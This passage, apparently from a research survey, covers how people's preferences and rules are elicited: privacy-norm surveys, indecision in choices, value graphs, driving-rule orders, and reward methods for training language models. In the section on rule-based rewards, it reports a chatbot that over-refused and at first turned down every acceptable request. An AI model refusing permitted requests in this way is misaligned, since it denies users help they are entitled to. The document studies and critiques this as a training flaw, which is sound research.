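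In *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018) applied this to internet-connected devices in the home. They combined eight devices, eight recipients, nine kinds of information and twelve conditions, plus the option of no condition. After they removed combinations that made little sense, such as a refrigerator reporting its owner's heart rate, 3,840 information flows remained. Each of 1,731 American adults scored about 80 flows that shared the same device and kind of information, from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable).

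To find the effect of a condition, the researchers compared flows that were otherwise identical. One such pair is "a fitness tracker sends its owner's exercise routine to the owner's doctor", with and without "if the owner has given consent". The same people scored both versions, so differences in strictness cancel out. These averages are invented:

| Recipient | No condition | With consent | Effect of consent |
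|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's family | 0.5 | 1.3 | +0.8 |
| The owner's doctor | −0.6 | 1.2 | +1.8 |

Consent raises both scores, but it raises the score for the doctor by 1.0 more. This difference is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. The researchers measured the effect of a recipient in the same way, using the owner's immediate family as the baseline.

They then tested whether each difference was larger than chance would explain. Consent, an emergency and notifying the owner each made a significant difference in at least 85% of the tests. Anonymity, a price discount and a promise not to store the information each did so in fewer than 10%. But the researchers divided the usual threshold for significance by 576, the number of tests of conditions, and only about 37 people answered each set of questions. The tests could therefore have missed real differences,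 and people may care about anonymity more than these figures suggest.

The survey used absolute feedback, so it also shows which conditions make a flow acceptable. The average score was positive for every recipient when the condition was consent, between 0.58 and 1.38, but fell between −1.51 and −1.24 when the purpose was advertising. Adding the condition "if its privacy policy permits it" raised scores, but they stayed below zero for nearly all recipients, which comparisons alone could not have shown.

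*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of Privacy Regulation* (2019) applies the method to COPPA, the American law on children's online privacy, which sets conditions for companies that collect data from children. Parents generally accepted flows of data from smart toys when the description included one of these conditions, and rejected the same flows without it. So the conditions in the law broadly match the ones parents care about.

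The layout of the smart-home survey may have affected the size of the effects. People scored each recipient's conditions in one table, with "if the owner has given consent" close to "if the information is used for advertising", so they may have spread their scores out more than if they had seen one flow at a time. They also always scored the unconditional flows first. This can't explain the whole pattern, because most conditions raised the scores while advertising and indefinite storage lowered them.

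### Asking which feature decided the choice

Asking people what drives their choices is a quicker way to find out. Wilde and colleagues suggested this after their factory study, and Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) had already tried it with simulated driving in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*. People watched two clips of a car and said which they preferred. They then answered a feature query by choosing which of seven features, including speed and distance from other cars, was most responsible for their preference.

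The method assumes that a feature is more likely to be the answer if it has a large weight and differs a lot between the clips:

P(person names feature f) = exp(β × wf × df) / the sum of exp(β × wi × di) over all features.

Here w is the feature's weight, d is the difference between the clips on that feature, and β is higher for people who answer more reliably. Suppose a car has only two features. Distance has a weight of 0.5 and differs by 2 units, so its weighted difference is 1.0. Speed has a weight of 0.2 and differs by 3 units, so its weighted difference is 0.6. If β is 2.5, the person names distance 73% of the time.

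If the person names distance, the software infers that 2 × w(distance) is probably more than 3 × w(speed), which would mean distance has more than 1.5 times the weight of speed. The comparison alone would show only which clip had the higher total.

Ten students compared clips in 20 questions with an extra feature query and 20 without. They later saw how a car would drive after learning from each set, and 74% of the time they preferred the driving learned with feature queries. This is partly because each question with a feature query gave the software two answers instead of one. Still, most students thought the extra query had helped them compare the clips. They could also skip it, and in simulations the software learned better when unsure users skipped it than when they had to guess.

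A feature query takes only one extra answer, while a survey that varies the context has to present the same case repeatedly under different conditions. But a feature query relies on people knowing why they chose, which Morris and colleagues found they often do. Changing the context avoids this reliance because the effect appears in the judgments themselves. It also shows what would change a person's mind. Someone who rejects a refrigerator's report to its manufacturer might say the recipient was the problem, yet accept the same report if the company had asked for consent.

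In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) combine the two approaches. They argue that context often changes how much a feature matters while the underlying preference stays the same. Someone who wants a kitchen robot to be safe still wants this when the stove is off, but the robot's distance from the stove no longer matters. The researchers show people two situations and ask in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. If the stove is off in both, the person can call them equal, and the system learns that 2 steps away is as good as 10.

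Twelve people used this method to teach a simulated robot how far to stay from a person and from a stove while carrying a utensil. They rated the results higher than those of a version that ignored context, though the ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 answers per feature. Six of the twelve wanted much the same relationship between the utensil's sharpness and the distance from a person, while the other six described five different variations, which an average over everyone would have hidden.

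### Conditions in combination

It is risky to turn a factor's average effect into a rule, because the effect can depend on other factors. In the smart-home survey, "other devices in the home" averaged a positive score as a recipient under six conditions and a negative score under five. An emergency made information flows to every recipient acceptable, except those to government intelligence agencies. People also minded less when information about their eating habits came from a refrigerator than when it came from any other device.

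Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Apthorpe and colleagues attached only one condition to each flow, so their results can't show whether people would accept a flow with consent if the company also stored the information indefinitely. Twelve conditions make 66 pairs, so testing every pair would take about five times as many questions. The number of combinations grows even faster for options on display. With ten options, a model with fixed scores has 9 numbers to estimate, and Seshadri and colleagues' model has 89. A model that allowed every possible set to have its own effects would have 4,097.

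People may also fill in the details of an invented scenario differently. One participant in the smart-home survey wrote afterwards that they were more wary of approving flows with consent because customers often "consent" by accepting a privacy policy they haven't read. Others who rated such flows highly may have imagined a clear request that the owner could refuse.

Experience with the devices made little difference. The 36% of participants who owned a smart-home device gave slightly higher scores than the rest for most conditions, by at most 0.17 points, and the two groups' averages never fell on opposite sides of the line between acceptable and unacceptable. But owners were also judging descriptions, and the survey did not test whether they would refuse the same flows when setting up their own devices.

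## Can choices in single cases reveal what people want from a whole rule?

A survey could vary every feature of a robot's trip and still miss what people want from all the trips together, such as a fair distribution of noise. Flanigan and Si show that even a learner with unlimited data can find out nothing about an inseparable priority like this one from choices in single cases.

### Two trips past two rooms

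Flanigan and Si's example is about sharing out two goods, but it also works for noise. Suppose a robot makes one delivery in the morning and one in the evening. Each time it can drive past the print shop or the sewing room, and the noise is equally annoying in both. The manager cares only that the two rooms share the noise.

The manager finds either route acceptable when asked about the morning trip or the evening trip alone. These answers fit both a rule that always sends the robot past the print shop and a rule that alternates between the rooms, but the manager wants only the alternating rule.

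In Flanigan and Si's model, a person has several priorities, and each one ranks whole rules by giving every rule F a score u(F). Each priority also has a weight ω, and the weights add up to 1. The overall value of a rule is

U(F) = ω₁u₁(F) + ω₂u₂(F) + … + ωₘuₘ(F).

To answer a question about one trip, the person has to work out what each priority implies for it. Flanigan and Si assume that people consider everything the rule might do on other trips and treat no possibility as special. Sending the morning robot past the sewing room makes the rule fairer if the evening robot passes the print shop, but less fair by the same amount if the evening robot also passes the sewing room. These effects cancel out, so fairness doesn't affect the answer.

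Now suppose the manager also cares a little about speed, and the route past the print shop is slightly faster. Fairness has a weight of 0.9 and speed a weight of 0.1.

| Rule | Fairness | Speed | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always past the print shop | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Print shop in the morning, sewing room in the evening | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Sewing room in the morning, print shop in the evening | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
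| Always past the sewing room | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because fairness cancels out, the manager answers both questions based on speed and tends to choose the print shop each time. From these answers, a standard learning method would produce a rule based only on speed, which always sends the robot past the print shop. That rule has a value of 0.10, close to the worst possible. The learned rule gets worse as the manager cares more about fairness.

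Flanigan and Si prove that no method can recover the weight of a priority that cancels out perfectly, however many single cases people judge. A manager who gives fairness a weight of 0.9 and one who gives it no weight differ only in how consistently they choose the faster route, and noise in their choices could also explain that difference.

A priority that only partly cancels out can be just as misleading. Suppose the print shop is already loud, so the manager thinks it should get 55% of the trips. With two trips, the robot comes closest by making one past each room. But always using the sewing room would miss the target by more than always using the print shop. The manager therefore cares slightly more about avoiding the first mistake, and both answers lean towards the print shop. The learner again infers that the robot should always go there, although the manager wanted a nearly even split.

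These results depend on people giving no special attention to any one possibility for the other trips. A manager who knows that the evening robot passes the print shop would send the morning robot past the sewing room, and that answer would reveal the wish for fairness. Designers could therefore say what the robot does on its other trips before asking about one of them. This is easy with two trips, but with thousands they would have to describe the overall pattern. If they say nothing, people may guess, and their answers will partly reflect those guesses.

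If the noise in people's answers follows a logistic curve, Flanigan and Si's model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model under two conditions. First, each priority must be perfectly separable, meaning that the gain from choosing one option over another is the same whatever the rule does in other cases. Second, people must always be able to decide, even when their reasons are weak or evenly balanced.

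### Choices people have not made

People may be unable to decide even if all their priorities are separable. Flanigan and Si add up the weighted reasons for each option separately, instead of immediately subtracting one from the other. The person is indifferent if both totals are small, and in conflict if they are large but nearly equal.

Two thresholds define "small" and "nearly equal". A person is indifferent if the reasons for both options add up to less than τᵣ. Otherwise, they are in conflict if the difference between the two totals is less than τₖ times their sum. These examples use invented totals and set both thresholds to 0.25:

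| Reasons for A | Reasons for B | Sum | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Prefers A |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.05 | Conflict |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Indifference |

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two scores, so it treats the last two rows alike. The person in the second row may be torn between a blocked fire exit and frightened patients, while the person in the third barely cares. If both have to choose, the data will show a slight preference for A in each case.

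In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney, giving each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. One group of 62 people could answer that a coin flip should decide, while another group of 60 had to pick a patient.

| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Flip a coin |
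|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip allowed | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |
| Forced to choose | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | – |

If people who would have chosen the coin flip picked at random when forced to choose a patient, the more popular patient would have received about 77% of the forced votes. If they split in the same way as people who had decided, the figure would have been 89%. The actual figure was 83%, which differs significantly from both. Assuming the groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the people who would have chosen the coin flip picked the more popular patient. Many of them therefore leaned towards one patient but didn't want that preference to decide the outcome.

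Their reasons are less clear. McElfresh and colleagues mention several possibilities, including conflict between the patients' good and bad features and a reluctance to "play god". Some people may also have thought a lottery was the fairest way to allocate a kidney. For them, choosing a coin flip expresses a firm preference about the rule, and it would be a mistake to treat it as indecision.

Flanigan and Si looked for signs of indecision in 20 interviews from an earlier study, in which each person talked through three kidney choices. They found at least one sign in 18 interviews, and in eight they found signs on two or more of the choices. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." But they also counted hedging and self-correction as signs, and these are common when people think aloud, so fewer than 18 people may have been in real conflict.

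### Letting people say they are undecided

Flanigan and Si used simulated people to estimate how much damage forced choices do. Each simulated person had weights for five features of the candidates for a benefit such as a kidney. The learner asked about pairs of candidates and assumed that the answers followed the Bradley–Terry model. When simulated people were indifferent or conflicted, they chose at random, by the most important feature that favoured one candidate clearly enough, or by which candidate was more like themselves.

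| How undecided people chose | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.5% | 21% |
| By the most important decisive feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| By similarity to themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is how far the learned rule's choices fall short of the best candidate on average, as a share of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates. The worst-case loss is its largest mistake in any one decision, as a share of the largest possible gap. Forced choices did little harm on average, but the learned rule could make large mistakes in unusual cases. Its weights were also wrong by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error, which matters if someone uses them to describe what the person values.

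In a second set of simulations, the simulated people could report that they were undecided. With moderate thresholds of 0.4, the learner needed about 25 questions to bring the total error in the weights below 0.05, on a scale where 2 is the maximum. With forced choices, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though these simulated people followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. When the learner discarded the questions that people couldn't decide, the error after 100 questions was 0.34. Having people say which kind of indecision they felt made almost no difference.

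A report of indecision is useful because it sets both an upper and a lower limit on a weight, while a choice sets only one of them. If a user can't decide whether avoiding a zone is worth a 30-second delay because the two routes seem equally good, the zone's weight must be close to 30 seconds.

No human data support the figure of 75 questions. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately apart from some noise, whereas real people might say "undecided" to avoid the effort of choosing. The learner also picked questions whose answers would be especially informative, and Flanigan and Si warn that the benefit may be smaller with randomly chosen questions. Forced choices worked better when the simulated people were undecided about nearly everything, as long as they still answered exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

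Reporting indecision doesn't help with the two rooms, because a manager who calls both routes acceptable still hasn't said anything about sharing the noise. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words first, then using their choices to estimate how much weight each priority gets. For a priority like fairness between the rooms, which cancels out completely, people would also have to answer questions about more than one case. Flanigan and Si have not yet tested this approach.

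### Asking which value is wiser

In the moral graph project, researchers asked people directly about the values that should guide a chatbot. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes a sample of 500 people who were representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and one from someone asking about the weapons used in the January 6 riot.

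A second chatbot, based on GPT-4, interviewed participants about what the answer should take into account. If someone replied with a slogan or a rule, it asked what good the rule was meant to protect, or about a time when the participant had acted on it. It then summarised the participant's value on a card as a list of things to pay attention to. Two cards about honesty might differ, with one listing doubts a chatbot should admit about its evidence and the other listing ways its words could be misunderstood. The researchers report that 97% of participants ended up with a card.

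Participants then read three short stories, also written by GPT-4, about people who had replaced one value with another in a particular situation. In one, a parent who used to focus on discipline now tried to awaken the child's curiosity. Participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. If most agreed that the person had and few disagreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. This is relative feedback about values, but each arrow applies only in a stated context, such as advising someone in distress.

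The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers identified the leading values with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, which passes support along the arrows. If one person judges B wiser than A and another judges C wiser than B, the first judgment also counts in favour of C. Someone can therefore help raise a value's rank without having seen that value.

The arrows were largely consistent, with only one small group forming a cycle. According to *OpenAI x DFT*, the project's first report, of the 71 arrows that had enough votes, the researchers dropped only 2 for disagreement about their direction. When participants saw where their own value stood between one judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% thought its position was fair.

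The stories may explain much of this agreement. The researchers had told GPT-4 to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and they accept that a convincing story might sway people. They could test this by showing other people an equally persuasive story about the opposite change. If many approved of that change too, the arrows would partly reflect how persuasively GPT-4 writes.

The researchers also tested whether the values applied beyond the question that produced them. Participants saw a mixed list of values and picked those they thought wise for their own question. They picked 38.2% of the values that came from that question and 38.3% of those from other questions. The researchers conclude that the values generalise well, but the same result would appear if the cards describing the values were too vague to distinguish a question about abortion from one about weapons.

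Judging values in context doesn't solve the problem of the two rooms either. A card describes what to consider in one conversation, so it can't easily express the wish that a chatbot treat Democrats and Republicans equally across thousands of conversations. Participants also judged the values and the process without using a chatbot trained on those values. *OpenAI x DFT* predicts that satisfaction will probably fall once the graph has consequences that some people dislike.

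### An order of driving rules

People may approve of a general rule because they don't foresee what it implies, as some participants in the factory study may have done. Researchers can test for this by working out what a rule implies in many cases and asking people about those cases. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) did this for self-driving cars. Experts who hadn't seen people's choices wrote 14 rules and ranked them by priority, with avoiding collisions with pedestrians and cyclists at the top and staying in lane near the bottom.

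The researchers then created 92 simulated traffic scenarios, each with several ways for the car to drive through it. They showed 65 experienced drivers pairs of videos and asked which showed more reasonable driving. The drivers gave 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs, and the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to combine the answers and find which video the group preferred in each pair.

The experts' order ranks the rules by importance but gives them no weights. A drive's rank depends first on the most important rule it breaks, and the less important that rule is, the better the drive. If that rule is the same for two drives, the one with the smaller breach is better. Any number of lane violations is therefore better than one collision.

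The experts' order could not rank 118 pairs, mostly because the main breaches involved rules that the experts had not ranked against each other. It matched the crowd in 78.9% of the rest. Logistic regression, which learned a weight for each rule from the crowd's choices, reached 79.1% on all pairs, and a random forest, a more flexible model, reached 82.3%. The order was written in advance, yet it did nearly as well as the typical driver, who agreed with the crowd 84.1% of the time.

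Disagreement between drivers doesn't explain all the errors. Even with a small learned model to fill the gaps, the order matched drivers' choices in only 86.8% of the pairs on which they agreed most, compared with 93.3% for the random forest. In one pair, a car either came far too close to a vehicle on its right or went slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The order ranked going onto the wrong side as worse, but all 14 drivers preferred it. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring breaches of a higher rule that fall below a threshold learned from such choices.

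The learned models made a different kind of mistake. In another pair, the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle. The experts' order and 29 of 34 drivers preferred hitting the vehicle, but the random forest and logistic regression both preferred hitting the pedestrian. They had learned from single cases and had nothing to guarantee that a pedestrian's safety came first. (The videos didn't always show clearly whether a collision had happened, which made the drivers' answers less reliable.)

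Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, tested a new order on the same choices. They sorted their rules into groups, such as safety, road compliance and predictability, and ranked the groups. This order matched the crowd's choice in 80.9% of pairs. When they kept safety at the top but rearranged the other groups separately for each scenario, the figure rose to about 86%. They take this as evidence that people's priorities depend on the context. Some of the gain may be chance, because they seem to have chosen each arrangement to fit the same choices they scored it on. A scenario has only about 18 pairs on average, and there are 24 ways to arrange four groups.

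One scenario gives a clearer reason to change the order of the rules. Several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The general order favours swerving or changing lanes to keep a safe distance, but most drivers preferred the car to stay on course. Chang and colleagues suggest that people judge a breach less harshly when someone else causes it, a distinction missing from the rules.

Drivers in these studies judged single drives, and each rule applied within a single drive, so the results can't show how people want a car to behave across many trips. The drivers also never saw the order itself. If they had, some might have kept the rule and changed their minds about the case. A mismatch between a rule and a choice therefore doesn't show which of the two needs another look.

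Even people who agree on a rule and its rank may have different behaviour in mind. Chang and colleagues tried two definitions of "stay on the correct side of the road", one requiring the whole car to be on the correct side and the other only its centre. Switching from the first to the second reversed which option the rule order ranked higher in 69 pairs, and lowered the order's match with the crowd from 81% to 79%. If asked, people would probably agree that cars should stay on the correct side without considering which definition they meant.

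## How do training methods turn rules and comparisons into a reward?

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward for every answer, so developers have to decide what counts as breaking a rule and how much a violation should lower the reward. They derive that reward from rules and comparisons in four main ways, and methods that start from the same rules can reward different answers.

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot how to get mould off a bathroom wall, and the developer has three rules for the answer. Both answers below recommend bleach, which gives off toxic gas when it mixes with certain other cleaners.

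| Rule | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn about dangers | 3 | No warning | Says never to mix bleach with other cleaners |
| Give every step | 2 | Gives them all | Leaves out drying the wall |
| Use at most 80 words | 2 | 70 words | 90 words |

### Comparing under a written principle

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained a chatbot to avoid harm without any human labels of harmful answers. People write a short list of principles, the constitution, and a language model applies it. Given answers A and B and a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful", the model picks one. Many such choices then train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula,

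P(B chosen over A) = S(r(B) − r(A)),

where r is the reward and S is the formula's logistic curve. If the AI judge picks B in 80% of comparisons like this one, the reward model learns to put B about 1.39 points above A.

The principle does not appear in the formula and affects the reward only through the choices, so a developer who changes the principle has to collect new choices and retrain the reward model. This is much quicker when a language model makes the choices. But *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) objects that a principle this general leaves the AI judge to decide what counts as harmful, so one judge might think of the fumes while another might see only a harmless cleaning tip.

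Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, avoid the retraining by making the principle an input. Their reward model reads a principle, a request and a group of answers, writes out its reasoning, and then scores and ranks the answers:

reward = f(principle, request, answer).

The model should score B above A under the rule "put warnings first", and A above B under "favour short, complete instructions". It sees all the answers when it assigns these scores, so they are less absolute than they look. Training also penalises the model more for reversing the order of two answers that deserve 5 and 2 than for reversing two that deserve 2 and 1, so the size of a difference matters as well as its direction.

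To produce the correct rankings for the benchmark that tests such reward models, four language models ranked the answers, and an algorithm looked for the longest ranking that enough of them supported. Two people then checked whether each ranking followed its principle. They agreed with each other 89% of the time, and the researchers kept the 1,002 rankings that both accepted. However, the two people only reviewed rankings they were shown, and they might have ranked the answers differently themselves.

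### Checking each rule and adding up the results

Mu and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, split a safety policy into statements that a language model can check one at a time, such as "the response contains a short apology". The checker gives each statement a probability φ of being true, and

reward = r(answer) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where r comes from an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons of helpfulness.

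Nobody has to state the weights. The written policy implies a ranking: for a request that the chatbot should refuse, a brief and polite refusal is best, a preachy one is worse, and an answer that complies is worst of all. A language model writes examples of each kind, four for each of about 6,700 prompts, and a computer finds weights that reproduce the rankings. For each pair, the error is

max(0, 1 + reward of the worse answer − reward of the better one),

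which falls to zero once the better answer leads by a full point.

Suppose the helpfulness model gives A 2.0 and B 1.2, the checker puts the probability of a warning at 0.05 for A and 0.95 for B, and the policy ranks B first. If the other two weights are zero, B leads by 1.2 − 2.0 + 0.9w, so w must be at least 2. If the helpfulness model scored A even higher relative to B, w would have to be larger, so a weight fitted this way is meaningful only relative to the reward model it corrects.

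Researchers on the team judged answers from three versions of a chatbot without knowing which version had written each one. The requests included 283 that the chatbot should answer and 70 that it should refuse.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Acceptable requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety judgments added | 100% | 84.7% |
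| Rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave the best balance if both kinds of mistake count equally, as in the researchers' combined measure. A developer who treats avoiding unsafe content as a constraint might still choose the version trained on human judgments.

That version was cautious partly because of how comparisons convey rules. After its first training run, it refused every acceptable request in the evaluation. The annotators had detailed instructions, but their data for acceptable requests included too few refusals ranked at the bottom, so the reward model never learned that such refusals were bad. The researchers had to fix the data before they could make the comparison in the table.

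Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, do without a separate helpfulness score. Each request has its own rubric, a grader marks each criterion 1 or 0, and

reward = (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …),

where b is the mark. Answer A keeps the rules on steps and length, so it gets 4/7, or 0.57. Answer B keeps only the rule on warnings and gets 3/7, or 0.43. Training would therefore favour the answer without the warning.

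Language models wrote the roughly 110,000 rubrics. They drafted criteria by referring to a sample answer, merged the drafts of several models, and then used two excellent answers to add harder criteria that would separate excellent answers from good ones. The open model Qwen3-14B, after training on these rubrics, scored 69.3 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, while GPT-5 scored 67.2. But HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with known answers, the trained model scored 58.5 and GPT-5 scored 85.7. Some of the trained model's HealthBench score may therefore reflect practice at satisfying rubrics rather than better medical ability.

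### Preferences and violations together

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot from DeepMind that learned from two kinds of human judgment. People chose between answers, and they also judged whether an answer broke a particular rule. The comparisons trained one reward model. The judgments of violations trained another, which takes the rule as an input and estimates the probability v that an answer breaks it. In its simplest form, the reward for this design is

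reward = r(answer) − λ₁v₁ − λ₂v₂ − …,

where each λ is the penalty for breaking a rule.

A developer could use the violation judgments for the rule on warnings and leave completeness and length to the comparisons. Suppose people slightly prefer A, so that r is 1.0 for A and 0.4 for B, and v is 0.90 for A and 0.05 for B. With a penalty of 1, A gets 0.10 and B gets 0.35. With a penalty of 0.5, A gets 0.55 and B gets 0.375. The winner changes at a penalty of about 0.71, so asking separately about violations does not remove the need for a weight. (Safe RLHF adjusts this penalty during training to keep the average cost within a limit.)

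Sparrow broke its rules 8% of the time when people tried to make it do so. Mu and colleagues point out that Sparrow's method needed more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations, whereas they hand-labelled only 518 answers to tune their checker.

### Working back from comparisons to rules

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) starts from the choices and looks for the principles behind them. It searches for the list c that gives

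the highest agreement between the original choices and an AI judge's choices under c,

with at most n principles on the list. A language model first suggests principles that could explain the choices. The method groups similar suggestions, keeps one from each group, tests how well each reproduces the choices, and drops those that do badly. The resulting list describes the data, and a developer can also use it as a constitution to produce new comparisons.

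High agreement does not show that people were following these principles. If someone prefers B to A, both "warn about dangers" and "prefer the longer answer" may explain the choice. The data can separate these explanations only if it includes a pair in which the longer answer lacks the warning.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, derive a separate rubric for each request. A language model sees a preferred and a rejected answer and writes down what distinguishes them, as "hard rules" stated in the request and broader "principles" such as sound reasoning. The same model then judges the pair again using the rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if it leads to the wrong choice. They don't add up marks for the criteria. Their reward model reads the rubric with both answers and names the better one:

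preference = judge(request, rubric, answer A, answer B).

They call the original choices human preferences, but other reward models ranked the answers to the medical and science questions.

In one experiment on what rubrics add, one commercial model wrote rubrics and another judged pairs of answers. The judge averaged 71.3 across ten tests with the rubrics and 64.9 without them. On a test of following precise instructions, rubrics raised its score from 13.2 to 42.5, but on ordinary chat they lowered it from 89.6 to 79.6. Written criteria seem to help most when the request includes requirements that a judge can check.

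In *ARCANE* (2026), Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht train a "manager" model to question the person who sets a task and then write a weighted rubric for other models to follow. The reward is again a weighted sum,

reward = w₁ν₁ + w₂ν₂ + …,

but the weights add up to 1, and each check ν can take any value from 0 to 1. The researchers argue that scores, comparisons and rubrics would all teach the manager the same order of outputs, as long as they reflect the same hidden preference. People's answers may not meet this condition, since their scores and comparisons can put the same two answers in opposite orders. In practice, ARCANE learned from 219 ready-made rubrics, with a language model playing the person who answers the questions. Its training therefore does not test whether comparisons alone would produce the same rubrics.

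### When a sum and a comparison pick different winners

A judge can also compare two answers on each rule in turn. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, have a language model give a verdict v on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better), and calculate

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …).

B is much better than A on warnings (2) but slightly worse on steps (−1) and length (−1). Its score is (3 × 2 − 2 × 1 − 2 × 1)/7, or 0.29. The score is positive, so B wins, although A won the weighted sum of yes-or-no marks with the same weights.

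The difference arises because B narrowly misses two rules, while A ignores one completely. Yes-or-no marks give a near miss the same score as a complete failure. Scoring can avoid this with partial marks. If B earned 1 for its warning, 0.7 for its steps and 0.8 for its length, its weighted sum would be 0.86, higher than A's 0.57.

Comparing also lets the judge adapt the criteria to the pair. In the Open Rubric System, the judge first lists how two answers differ, then writes weighted criteria for those differences, guided by a general document about what makes an answer good. If both answers give a clear warning, the judge does not need a criterion for that. The weights can vary from pair to pair, so the judge's verdicts across pairs may not fit any single scale.

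### Human scores and comparisons of the same answers

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tested scoring against comparing by collecting both kinds of human judgment on the same answers. For each request, annotators saw two answers and scored the helpfulness of each on a five-point scale. They then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie.

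The researchers trained reward models on each kind of judgment, starting from the same language model. The models that learned from scores minimised the squared error. One that learned from comparisons used

error = −m × log S(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The researchers then tested how well the models picked the preferred answer in RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs.

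| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Comparisons without strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons with strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores, then comparisons with strength | 93.7 |

Scores and comparisons did about equally well, as long as the comparisons included the strength of the preference. Using both helped a little. But the annotators saw both answers when they scored them, so the scores were already partly comparative. The result doesn't show how well scores would have done if annotators had seen only one answer at a time.

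Wang and colleagues also report that when two answers had the same helpfulness score, people still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time. This suggests that comparisons pick up finer differences, but chance could produce much of this agreement. If three people see no difference and each picks one answer at random as "slightly better", all three agree a quarter of the time. The researchers also collected up to five judgments per pair and kept the three most similar, which makes chance agreement more likely, because at least three of five such random judgments always favor the same answer.

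The two kinds of reward model also have different uses. The model trained on scores usually gives numbers between 0 and 4, where 3 means mostly helpful, so a developer can discard every answer below 3. The best model trained on comparisons gave rewards from −33.50 to 2.65 on RewardBench, which are meaningful only when compared with the rewards for other answers to the same request.

### The same test with AI judges

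Jia and colleagues had one AI judge use the same general principles either to score answers one at a time or to compare them. On four benchmarks that test agreement with recorded preferences, the judge averaged 86.1 when scoring and 89.4 when comparing. When it compared answers without listing their differences, its average fell to 87.5, so more than half of the advantage depended on that step.

They also trained a language model with each kind of reward. It averaged 69.4 on five tests after training on single scores, 71.3 after training on comparisons, and 68.4 with an ordinary reward model. About half of the gain from comparing came from one test, JudgeMark-v2, and comparing did slightly worse on another, EQ-Bench.

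In another experiment, the advantage disappeared once the scoring judge had a rubric. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models on the same requests with rewards from the same AI judge. These are their average results:

| Reward | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10 | 35.8 | 63.0 |
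| Comparison with a reference answer | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| Score from 1 to 10, guided by a rubric | 40.1 | 67.1 |

A judge scoring without criteria must decide what a 7 means, while a rubric or a reference answer gives it something to measure against. GPT-4o both wrote the reference answers and judged the final tests, which may have favoured the models trained on comparisons. Both experiments compared judging methods using language models as the judges, so the results don't show which method works better for people.

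### What comparisons recover when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong

Methods that turn comparisons into a reward usually assume that every answer has one hidden score. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what training produces when this is false. They start from the actual probability that people prefer one answer to another, for each pair. Training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities come closest to the actual ones, and pairs that appear more often in the data count for more. In symbols, it minimises the average over the compared pairs of

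D(actual probability, S(r(y) − r(y′))),

where y and y′ are the two answers and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a prediction is from the truth.

Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 80% to 20%. No scores can reproduce this cycle. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the answers equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. If the data contain the A and C pair only a tenth as often as each of the others, the best fit puts A about 1 point above B and B about 1 point above C. It predicts that 88% of people prefer A to C, when only 20% do.

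A developer can change the reward by changing which pairs people see, even if nobody's preferences change. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions won't correct the error, because it comes from the model's form rather than from the sample.

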